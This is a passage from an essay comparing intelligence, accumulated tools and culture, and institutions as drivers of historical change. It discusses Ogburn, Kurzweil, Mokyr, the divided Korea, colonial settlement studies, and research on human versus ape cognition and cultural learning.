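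The compound-interest example shows how much depends on the answer. The society in it finds one new technique for every ten it has. Suppose that cleverer people would find two. After 50 centuries the stock would be

100 × 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 910,000

or nearly 80 times as large as before. Alternatively, the rate might depend on trade, population or leisure, in which case cleverer people would gain little. If ability was the same throughout, the historical record fits both possibilities.

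Ogburn could reasonably infer that societies can change enormously without any rise in inherited intelligence. That makes tools and knowledge a much better explanation of past differences than inborn ability. It doesn't show that extra intelligence would achieve little, and Ogburn didn't claim it did. He wrote that an improvement in inherent ability would lead to more inventions, and denied only that more inventions must mean ability had improved. Those who put intelligence first can reasonably say that history leaves their forecast open, but they can't count the lack of evidence as support.

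Ogburn's facts complicate Bostrom's suggestion that brain power is the main limit on civilisation. Invention sped up greatly while individual brains stayed much the same, so individual ability can't have set a fixed limit on the pace of invention. But the number of brains rose as better farming fed more potential inventors, and Ogburn noted that a larger population may mean "more applied mental ability". Total brain power and the stock of tools therefore grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

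Ogburn also described how ability might become a tighter limit in the future. As culture grows, children have more to learn, and he wondered whether people would one day need forty or fifty years to prepare for life. He expected them to cope by specialising. But a specialist knows a smaller share of what is available to combine, so a mind that could learn much faster might be more valuable in a society with a large stock of knowledge than in the ice age.

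### Kurzweil's accelerating technology

Ogburn hesitated to project his curve into the future, but Kurzweil (2001) did so with great confidence in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself rises.

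Computers are Kurzweil's main example. He pointed out that engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and put them together with screwdrivers and wire. Later engineers set the main features of a new computer and let existing computers work out twelve levels of the detailed design. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines built over the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The improvement had continued through five kinds of machinery, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

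He estimated that progress as a whole doubles its pace every decade. His best-known figures follow if each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before. Measured in years of progress at the pace of 2000, the first decade of the century would contain 20 years' worth, the second 40 and the third 80. The first 25 years would then contain

20 + 40 + 40 = 100

which is a full century of progress. All ten decades would contain 20,460 years' worth, or roughly the "twenty thousand years of progress" that Kurzweil predicted for the century.

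Those first 25 years are over, but nobody can check the forecast because there is no agreed unit for a year of progress. Speed per dollar can be measured, but only for computing. For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on the shrinking gaps between major advances, from fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. Ogburn's warning applies here, since people remember recent advances better and list more of them.

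Kurzweil's experience as an inventor also fits Ogburn's theory. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that most inventors fail, even though their devices work, because the conditions a product needs are not in place at the right time. This led him to study technology trends.

Kurzweil's argument also partly supports the intelligence-first view, though. He thought it clear that people without enhancement would eventually think too slowly for progress to keep accelerating, and his solution was to raise intelligence. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One of the first things they would invent, he wrote, is technology to make themselves even more intelligent, because their intelligence would be "no longer of fixed capacity".

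So Kurzweil had already accepted the objection that someone must invent the tools. In his account, tools drive progress while human ability stays the same, and later, tools and intelligence improve each other. He also predicted that most of civilisation's intelligence would eventually be nonbiological, so the same machines would count as both technology and intelligence. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky less than their slogans suggest.

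### Vinding on minds as tools

*When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, goes further than Ogburn. Vinding argues that a large system of tools designs every new machine, and that human ingenuity is only one part of that system, although it plays many roles. He therefore rejects the idea that people invent and tools merely help. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. The chipmaker Intel designs its next chips on computers that contain its own chips, and those computers do calculations that no person could.

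In a reply to critics, Vinding wrote that it is "tools all the way down". He treats RNA as a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built the many structures of the brain. In his view, the human brain is necessary for nearly everything people do, but it is never enough on its own. Progress in materials helps people harvest energy, and more energy makes better materials and new knowledge possible, so no single part of the system controls the rest.

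One objection is that people must still invent the tools. People saw how to improve the hammer, and people decided to found Intel. Vinding can answer that inventors needed tools too, including languages and notations they did not create. They did, but this shows only that minds and tools depend on each other. If everything that helps to reach a goal is a tool, then tools cause all social change by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. Defining intelligence broadly as the ability to reach goals creates the same problem.

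Vinding also predicts that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back, and people would again have to improve the whole economy. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that more intelligence alone would be enough, though how much doubt depends on how quickly those agents could find ways around the shortages.

Vinding's critics pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than a person with an average brain could have. Vinding replied that von Neumann was a genius at mathematics but would have been a poor choice to take over the world, and cited von Neumann's reported eagerness to bomb the Soviet Union at once. This reply shows that people can be brilliant at one thing and unwise about another, but it doesn't explain why von Neumann got so much more than other mathematicians out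 of much the same books, paper and colleagues. Vinding accepts that differences in IQ have important consequences in many situations, and this seems to be one of them.

### Hanson on capacity

Hanson has argued that the source of humanity's growing abilities matters less than people think. In their survey “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”, Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines might surpass people at science, manufacturing and strategy and then destroy what people value. In a 2012 comment on the survey, Hanson quoted this warning but replaced the words for machines with "descendants", and argued that it still made sense. He wrote that what matters is that later generations could have more capacity and different values, and that it makes little difference whether the capacity comes "from intelligence or raw physical power".

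He argues from long-term trends. Human capacity has grown throughout history, and its growth sped up greatly with the shift from primates to humans, then with farming, and then with industry. Values have changed faster when capacity grew faster. If lifespans don't shrink, each generation will therefore live alongside successors who are more powerful and more different from it than before. On this view, AI would intensify an old conflict between generations.

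Two of Hanson's three steps, farming and industry, support the view that tools are the main driver, because both began after human brains had reached about their present form. The objection that someone must invent the tools is about the cause of greater capacity, while his main argument is about its effects. But strong descendants without good minds might win a fight and still be unable to discover new materials or write better software. If growth in capacity depends on such inventions, its cause matters too, at least for predicting how long the growth will continue.

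One reader questioned the comparison in a reply to Hanson, writing that we could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" but would still need some reason to treat it like one. Another doubted that the old pattern would hold, because people have not usually been both able and willing to exterminate their ancestors. Both replies suggest that the kind of mind may matter as well as its capacity.

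### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that to understand AI's effects, people should study power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, humans became powerful by using tools and knowledge, while human biology stayed much the same. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, but they expect AI to take decades to transform economies.

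Power also depends on circumstances. Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that power is a property of both an AI system and the environment where people deploy it, and that people control the environment. For instance, a program that can plan a bank transfer has little power over money until somebody gives it access to an account. Narayanan was still defending the distinction between intelligence and power in October 2026, when The Ezra Klein Show titled an episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

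The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, because a high test score doesn't give anyone control over a factory. But it doesn't explain what makes power grow. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as something close to the ability to cause social change, so we should expect it to matter more than intelligence. Their historical argument repeats Ogburn's and has the same limit. People became powerful through tools while their brains hardly changed, but they had to invent those tools, and better inventors might have done it faster.

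Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, because people can make any new tool part of their own abilities. On this view, a more intelligent machine gives its users more power and leaves them in charge. That is plausible as long as the users add something. In chess they no longer add much, since even a grandmaster who overrules a leading program is more likely to worsen its play than improve it. If the same became true of research, people with AI would invent no more than the AI could invent alone, and their advantage would come from owning the laboratories and deciding what to build.

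## The case for institutions and power

Property law, company boards and governments determine who owns laboratories and who decides what to build. The third camp thinks that these institutions, and the people who control them, have shaped history more than ability or tools. Its main historical argument is that equally able people with similar tools have had very different histories, so something else must have made the difference.

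### China's early lead

By the early twelfth century, China had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. The oldest surviving printed book with a date, a copy of the Diamond Sutra, is from 868, and Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. A military manual of 1044 contained recipes for gunpowder. In 1088 the scholar Shen Kuo described a magnetised needle that pointed south, and Chinese sailors were steering by compass within a few decades. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that these three inventions had changed the world more than any empire or religion, but he called their origins obscure.

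But China had no industrial revolution at that time. Industrialisation began in eighteenth-century Britain and reached China on a large scale only in the twentieth century.

Historians who favour institutions point to how emperors governed China. The surest route to wealth and status was a government post, so ambitious young men spent years memorising the Confucian classics for the entrance examinations. A single court could also end a venture for the whole country. In the 1430s the Ming dynasty stopped sending Zheng He's huge fleets to the Indian Ocean, and China had no other ruler who might have continued the voyages. In Europe, by contrast, Christopher Columbus could ask Spain for support after the king of Portugal turned him down.

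Kenneth Pomeranz challenged this kind of explanation in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. In his view, England pulled ahead because it had coal nearby and could draw on land in the Americas, while China's main coalfields were far from the delta's workshops. Other economic historians think the gap opened earlier.

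China's history is good evidence that a society can produce world-changing inventions without industrialising. It is weaker evidence that institutions were the reason, because China and Britain also differed in coal, trade and empire. By 1700 their tools differed too, since European craftsmen were making air pumps and telescopes.

### Mokyr on why growth lasted

Europe's inventions also failed to start lasting growth for centuries. In the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the prize committee points out that income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly rose between the early 1300s and the early 1700s, although Europeans gained the printing press in that time. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5% a year in both countries. That sounds slow, but

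1.015⁴⁷ ≈ 2

so income doubles within a working life. The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining what changed.

Mokyr's explanation starts with two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a technical drawing. Propositional knowledge is knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly had the first kind, while natural philosophers, who had little contact with them, pursued the second. Inventors who didn't know why something worked struggled to improve it and wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines. From the sixteenth century, scholars began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments, and advances in each kind of knowledge started to help the other. An understanding of air pressure helped engineers improve the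 steam engine, and scientists then had new things to explain about how the engines worked.

According to Mokyr, knowledge alone was not enough. Britain also had many artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products people would buy, and it tolerated change. New technology hurts some people, who often have enough influence to stop it. Mokyr thinks the Enlightenment made Europeans more willing to accept such losses. He also thinks Parliament made it harder for privileged groups to block new methods, because it gave rival interests a place to bargain.

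In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr added an explanation of why open argument survived in Europe. Scholars in different countries exchanged letters and books, and expected others to challenge their claims. These scholars were hard to silence because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to a rival state. China had able scholars too, but one government ruled nearly all of them.

Mokyr gives knowledge a central place, as Ogburn did, but he thinks it accumulates quickly only under certain institutions, so his account doesn't fit neatly into any of the three camps. It doesn't require a rise in inborn ability, because anyone could learn the new methods. It also allows for AI to have a large effect. The Nobel Prize committee thinks AI could strengthen the link between knowing how to do something and knowing why it works, and so speed up the growth of useful knowledge.

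Mokyr doesn't take continued growth for granted. He asked in the title of his Nobel lecture whether progress can be sustained, according to *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. Smarter scientists would not remove the threats on the Nobel committee's list, which include overly dominant companies, limits on academic freedom and groups that block change because they expect to lose by it.

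### Korea after 1945

A better test would compare two societies that had the same people, tools and geography, and Korea comes close. Japan ruled the whole country until 1945, when Soviet forces occupied the north and American forces the south. The north abolished private ownership of land and capital and put the state in charge of the economy. The south kept private property and used markets and private incentives to develop industry, especially after General Park Chung Hee took power in 1961.

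Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), which they wrote together, treats the division of Korea as a natural experiment. The two halves had the same language, culture and climate, and about the same income per person. If anything, the North started ahead, with more minerals, the largest port on the Sea of Japan and the second-largest chemical complex in the world, although American bombing in the early 1950s probably wiped out any such lead.

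By 2000, income per person was $16,100 in the South and $1,000 in the North. Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, updated the comparison. South Korean income rose from below 10% of the American level in 1960 to over 70% today, and is about 45 times what it was in 1946. That works out at roughly 5% a year for 78 years:

1.05⁷⁸ ≈ 45

North Korean income has not risen in decades.

North and South Koreans were one people, so inborn ability can't explain the sixteenfold gap that opened between them within two generations. The tools each side inherited can't explain it either. Technology still mattered, because South Koreans grew rich by building ships, cars and electronics, but their institutions let them acquire that technology and profit from it.

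The three economists acknowledged that Korea is only one case, and an extreme one. Few people doubt that decades of totalitarian central planning do damage, but that doesn't show that smaller differences between market economies matter much. The two Koreas also had different allies, trading partners and sources of aid. It is also unclear which institutions made South Korea richer. Johnson emphasises its democracy, but the country had private property, export markets and 25 years of rapid growth under authoritarian rulers before it became democratic in the late 1980s.

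### The settlement study

Richer countries tend to have better institutions, but institutions may not be the reason they are richer. Wealth may pay for good courts, or some other factor, such as climate, may affect both wealth and institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), looked for something that had changed institutions long ago but had no other effect on incomes today, and chose the death rates of European colonists.

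Malaria and yellow fever killed huge numbers of Europeans in some colonies and very few in others. In one early settlement in Sierra Leone, 72% of European settlers died in the first year. Europeans knew about these dangers. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because too many of them would die, and the government chose Australia instead.

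Where Europeans could settle safely, they demanded secure property and limits on government power, because they would have to live under the rules themselves. Where they could not, a small elite set up "extractive" institutions, designed to take wealth from the local population. The Belgian Congo is the standard example. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argued that both kinds of institution largely survived independence.

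They tested the idea on 64 former colonies. They first used settler death rates to predict each country's score, from 0 to 10, for how well it protects investors from having the government seize their property. They then measured how income varied with the predicted score. Modern wealth can't have caused deaths two centuries ago, so the relationship can't be explained by riches producing good institutions. The method, called instrumental variables, works only if the old death rates affect today's incomes through institutions and in no other way.

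Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8. In the simple correlation, each extra point goes with a rise of 0.52 in the logarithm of income, so Chile should be about three times as rich:

0.52 × (7.8 − 5.6) ≈ 1.14, and e¹·¹⁴ ≈ 3.1

The two-step method gave a larger effect, which implied that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold. Chile was over 11 times as rich as Nigeria. The estimate is larger partly because the scores are rough, and errors in measuring a cause tend to make its effect look smaller than it is.

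The same diseases might still keep these countries poor, but "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argues that local adults had largely become immune. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers in the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers. The local soldiers' death rate was also lower than that of British soldiers stationed in Britain.

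A second study by the same three economists found a "reversal of fortune" among former colonies. Those that were more urban in 1500, such as the lands of the Aztecs and the Mughals, are now generally poorer than those that were less urban. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) puts the difference at about a third less income today for each additional 5 percentage points of urban population in 1500. The ranking reversed around 1800, as industrial technology spread. That timing fits the theory, because good institutions should matter most when there are new machines to invest in. It also means that much of the effect of institutions came from determining who could use a new technology.

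An early version of the settlement study by Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions, while Johnson estimates the share at 50 to 70%. He reran the analysis with 2023 incomes and found much the same pattern as with 1995 incomes.

These are shares of the gaps between countries, and much of the past century's large change happened in all of them. In Johnson's figures, incomes drifted upwards almost everywhere as new technology spread, while the gaps stayed about as wide. Health changed even more. New drugs and vaccines reached poor countries from the 1940s, and by 1980 most of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries had closed, although extractive institutions remained. Longer lives are a large social change, and here technology seems to have mattered more than institutions.

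### Is schooling more basic?

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raised the main objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). They pointed out that where many Europeans settled, they brought human capital as well as laws. Human capital is the economists' term for the skills, schooling and knowledge that make people productive. If it raised incomes directly, the old death rates affect today's incomes through human capital as well as through institutions, and the two-step method overstates the effect of institutions.

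The four economists also objected that a dictator who chooses not to seize property gets a high score, although no law or parliament stops him from seizing it tomorrow. The score therefore reflects his policy much more than the rules that bind him. They found that a country's level of schooling predicted its later growth better than legal limits on its rulers did. In their view, poor countries often escape poverty because a dictator adopts good policies, and better political institutions follow, as in South Korea.

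Johnson replies that the best-educated Europeans mostly went to places that don't fit this theory. Highly educated administrators ran India and built extractive institutions there, while many early settlers in America and Australia were indentured servants and convicts with little schooling. Mass education came later, and he thinks it came because settlers had a say in government. The prize committee found it very hard to separate the two explanations and advised readers to take the size of the estimate "with a grain of salt".

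The committee also discussed David Albouy's objection that the data gave 36 of the 64 countries death rates from somewhere else. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson defended their results in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), and the committee noted that the main results hold when researchers leave out Africa or cap the highest death rates. Institutions probably have a large effect on incomes, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

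If Glaeser and his co-authors are right, the intelligence-first view gains some support, but only if education counts as intelligence. Ogburn counted it as culture, and schools are also institutions that need funding. The study doesn't compare inborn ability, and a country can triple its years of schooling without any genetic change.

Schooling doesn't guarantee growth either. North Korea reports that nearly all its adults can read, but it is one of the poorest countries in Asia. Whether countries with higher test scores grow faster is a separate question.

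### Who decides what to build

Some sociologists object to the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Using the bicycle as their example, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that social groups decide which technologies succeed.

Pinch and Bijker concluded from the history of the bicycle that no engineering test could show which design was best until people agreed on what a bicycle was for. The standard bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed to it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, but women in long skirts and many older men saw it as dangerous. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win races. By the end of the 1890s, the standard was the low "safety" bicycle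 with a chain and air tyres, which far more people could ride.

The study explains persuasively why bicycles took the form they did. But the air tyre won races because of how rubber and air behave, and no group could have decided otherwise. Nor could anyone choose a chain-driven bicycle before metalworkers could make good chains. The political theorist Langdon Winner raised another problem in 1993. Researchers who study only the groups that took part in a decision may miss people who had too little power to take part, and a theory about power most needs to include those people.

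### AI as a kind of bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also help millions of strangers use one another's knowledge. A language model sums up what a vast number of authors wrote, much as a price sums up what many buyers and sellers want. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to see these models as independent minds in the making.

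Every such summary leaves things out, and what it leaves out can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants began sorting grain into a few broad grades. Buyers no longer had to inspect each load, so trade grew. But the owners of the grain elevators could buy good and poor grain from farmers, mix them until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and keep the difference. The farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how.

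Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that a more intelligent machine could replace a government department. During the Second World War, American officials had to divide materials between the army and civilians. They could not calculate how many tanks a refrigerator was worth, because people disagreed about what mattered. Officials also distort the information their superiors rely on. In Mao's China, inflated harvest figures led the central government to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if leaders use AI to judge their subordinates, the subordinates will learn to fool it.

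This is a strong argument against the idea that enough intelligence would make politics unnecessary, but a less convincing account of what AI can do. Farrell and Shalizi argue that statistical models handle unusual cases badly, including anything truly new, but the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture that Smith reports was new. Language models can also prove theorems and write programs, which markets can't, so the comparison works better for AI's effects on organisations than on research. Farrell and Shalizi avoid firm predictions and allow that AI may turn out to be very important.

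### Intelligence as a reason to rule

In a 2017 essay for Aeon, the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling others. Plato wanted philosophers to govern. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they could not reason well enough to direct their own lives. European colonisers said much the same about the peoples they conquered. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised people whom officials had classed as feeble-minded, partly on the basis of intelligence tests. Cave suggests that this history explains some of the fear of AI, since people who believe that the cleverest should rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them.

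The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, charging that the transhumanism popular among technology optimists owes less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics, as reported in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). Good's remark about "specially bred men and women" shows that the connection has some basis.

A belief's origins don't determine whether it is true. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but chemists are right about oxygen. Whether intelligent beings *should* rule is also a different question from whether they *will* become powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares fear machines because they expect the machines to gain power they have no right to.

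Cave's history is a useful warning against inferring intelligence from power. Colonisers took their power as proof that they were more intelligent, when their advantages included guns, ships and the smallpox that killed millions of people in the Americas. Anyone who explains dominance by intelligence therefore needs separate evidence of a difference in intelligence. Such evidence exists for humans and chimpanzees, but there was none for the British and the Indians.

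### If minds make institutions

Supporters of the intelligence-first view, whose first premise is that minds make institutions, can reply to this whole camp that better minds should make better institutions.

People certainly used their intelligence to create the institutions of both Koreas, but there is no sign that the founders of South Korea were cleverer than those of the North. In August 1945, two American officers working late at night picked the 38th parallel from a map as the line between the occupying armies. A Korean family's institutions depended on which side of that line the family lived on.

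The reply also has to explain why North Korea kept its economic system. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* argues that the failure of that system was clear by the 1980s, and that the leaders understood this but kept the system because it served their own interests.

Even people who reason perfectly can fail to agree on a reform that would benefit them all, because they cannot rely on each other's promises. Suppose a ruler takes 50 out of a national income of 100, and reform would raise the total to 300. The people could offer him 80 a year to step aside. He would gain 30, and they would have 220 instead of 50. But once he has given up power, they have no reason to keep paying, and he knows it. If he promises to reform and stay in office, they know he can take the money back later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this as a commitment problem.

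Much greater intelligence might provide a way out, perhaps by making it possible to design a promise that neither side could break. The Korean case can't rule that out, because everyone involved had ordinary human intelligence. But it does show that the effects of ability depend on the aims people use it for. A more intelligent Kim Il Sung might have run the economy better, or he might only have been harder to remove.

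## What made humans dominant: larger brains or shared culture

The only known case of a large rise in intelligence is the one that separated humans from other apes, so both sides rely on it. Supporters of the intelligence-first view cite it as their precedent, and their critics answer that people became dominant mainly by building on what others knew. The history of North and South Korea can't show what a large difference in ability would do, because the two populations had the same inborn ability. Ogburn's comparison of the ice age with 1922 can't show this either, because he assumed that inherited ability was constant.

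Human dominance is a single case, so it is weak evidence that intelligence generally brings dominance. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looked at other pairs of species and found that they don't fit this pattern. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, for example, but leopards sometimes kill them. The participant concluded that intelligence may bring dominance only above some threshold, and that nobody knows whether there is another threshold above us.

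### Working things out or copying them

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) attributes much of human dominance to reasoning about cause and effect. Nearly all animal food comes from other living things, which have evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators need many generations to evolve a way past a new defence. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, too quickly for their prey to evolve a response. Prehistoric people probably wiped out many large animals when they first reached new lands. This began long before farming, so humans were already formidable with simple tools.

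Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow from the insects around its mouth, fill it with smoke from burning termite nests and seal the other exits. They listen at the ground to decide where to dig. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the knot made a noise. The others dug where they heard the noise and found the armadillo at once. The man may have thought of the vine on the spot, but hunters had probably passed down the knowledge about insects and termite nests.

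Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people reason better than chimpanzees but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. The Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, for example, had no springy wood for a long bow, only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short, thin bows that, at rest, curved away from the archer, and lashed a web of sinew to the back, which stretches when the bow bends. They also needed lamps that burned seal fat without soot, waterproof stitches and a way to tell when sea ice was safe.

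The men of Sir John Franklin's expedition were capable but lacked such knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped his two ships off King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The crews had a large library and food for three years, but they never learned to live as the Netsilik did, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and sailed on through the Northwest Passage.

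The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups, while Amundsen had six companions. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had also weakened Franklin's men. Pinker also recognizes the value of learned skills, since he attributes the settlement of the Arctic much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to changes in the body. The two sides mainly disagree about how people came to have this equipment and whether anyone had to understand why it worked.

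Useful practices often develop without anyone understanding why they work. Women in Fiji avoid certain toxic sea creatures during pregnancy, which reduces poisoning, but they give quite different reasons for the taboo. Luck can also improve an invention that began with reasoning. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made even cruder rudders and hid them below the waterline because they were embarrassed. There, the plates kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and hunters improved the design over the next 50 years.

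Supporters of the cognitive niche explain copying as an easy way to share what clever people have worked out. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying alone would not have made people any better adapted. Suppose that knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10, and that working it out alone takes effort equal to 3, for a net gain of 7. The first people to copy gain nearly 10, so copying spreads. But prey and weather change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them learn outdated methods. Copying stops spreading when its average gain falls to 7, which leaves people no better off than before anyone copied. Culture makes a population better off only if people do more than copy blindly, for instance by imitating the most successful hunter or making small improvements to what they have learned.

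### Toddlers against apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If the extra tissue made people better at every kind of thinking, young children should outperform apes on all tasks. If it mainly helped people learn from one another, children should be ahead only on social tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children were two and a half years old, so they could talk but were still years away from starting school.

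All of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following somebody's gaze and copying a solution after watching a demonstration. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
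|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones, which is hard to explain if humans simply have more of every mental ability. But one task, copying a demonstrated solution, accounts for a third of the social score and had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead is much smaller but still clear, with an average of 68.5% against the chimpanzees' 48.5%.

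The children also beat both apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and lost only the one that required using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which would support Pinker's view. Testing older children wouldn't settle the matter, because they would do far better on the physical tasks but would also have had years of teaching. Dogs are a further complication, because they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet have never built anything.

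### The wheel experiments

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and two other colleagues published an experiment that simulated cultural generations in a laboratory in Lille. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an unbalanced wheel can get a faster start if its heavy side starts high. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

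In 14 such chains, the average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. After building, each student answered ten questions about which of two wheels would roll faster. The average score was 4.6 for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. Their wheels were no better, and a student who inherited a theory about one principle usually explored that principle and learned less about the other.

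A team in Lyon suspected that the test questions were flawed. Each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong, so students who assumed it must sometimes be right would have lost marks. The team removed that option and wrote longer tests. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that this time understanding rose along with speed.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the wheel experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. These participants also made faster wheels. Their scores on the original kind of test had no clear connection with wheel speed, but people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. The researchers concluded that the test measured skill at comparing wheels, while participants had practised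 building them.

Even the Lille students did not search blindly. With 12 positions on each of four spokes, there are

12⁴ = 20,736

possible arrangements, and a chain of five people could try only 25 of them. Most of the students' wheels were either balanced or heavier on the upper side that would help them start. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a device they can't explain. It isn't evidence that they could do so without any feel for how objects move. Copying and reasoning may not even be separate activities in the brain. A 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, found that people use their brain's technical-reasoning network when they watch somebody make a tool.

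### How many minds a technology needs

If technology depends on learning from others, a society with too few people to learn from might lose some of it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) argues that over the next 8,000 years or so Tasmanians lost valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, nets, barbed spears and cold-weather clothing. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Henrich attributes the losses to the size of the population, not to any change in their brains.

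In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better, through luck or insight. Let α be how far the most common result falls short of the original, β how widely the results vary, and N the number of learners. In each generation, average skill changes by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

A harder skill has a larger α, and a larger population is more likely to include somebody who improves on the original. Skill rises if the population size, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 616 people for a fairly simple skill, with α/β = 7, and about 4,550 for a harder one, with α/β = 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep getting better at the simpler skill while slowly losing the harder one.

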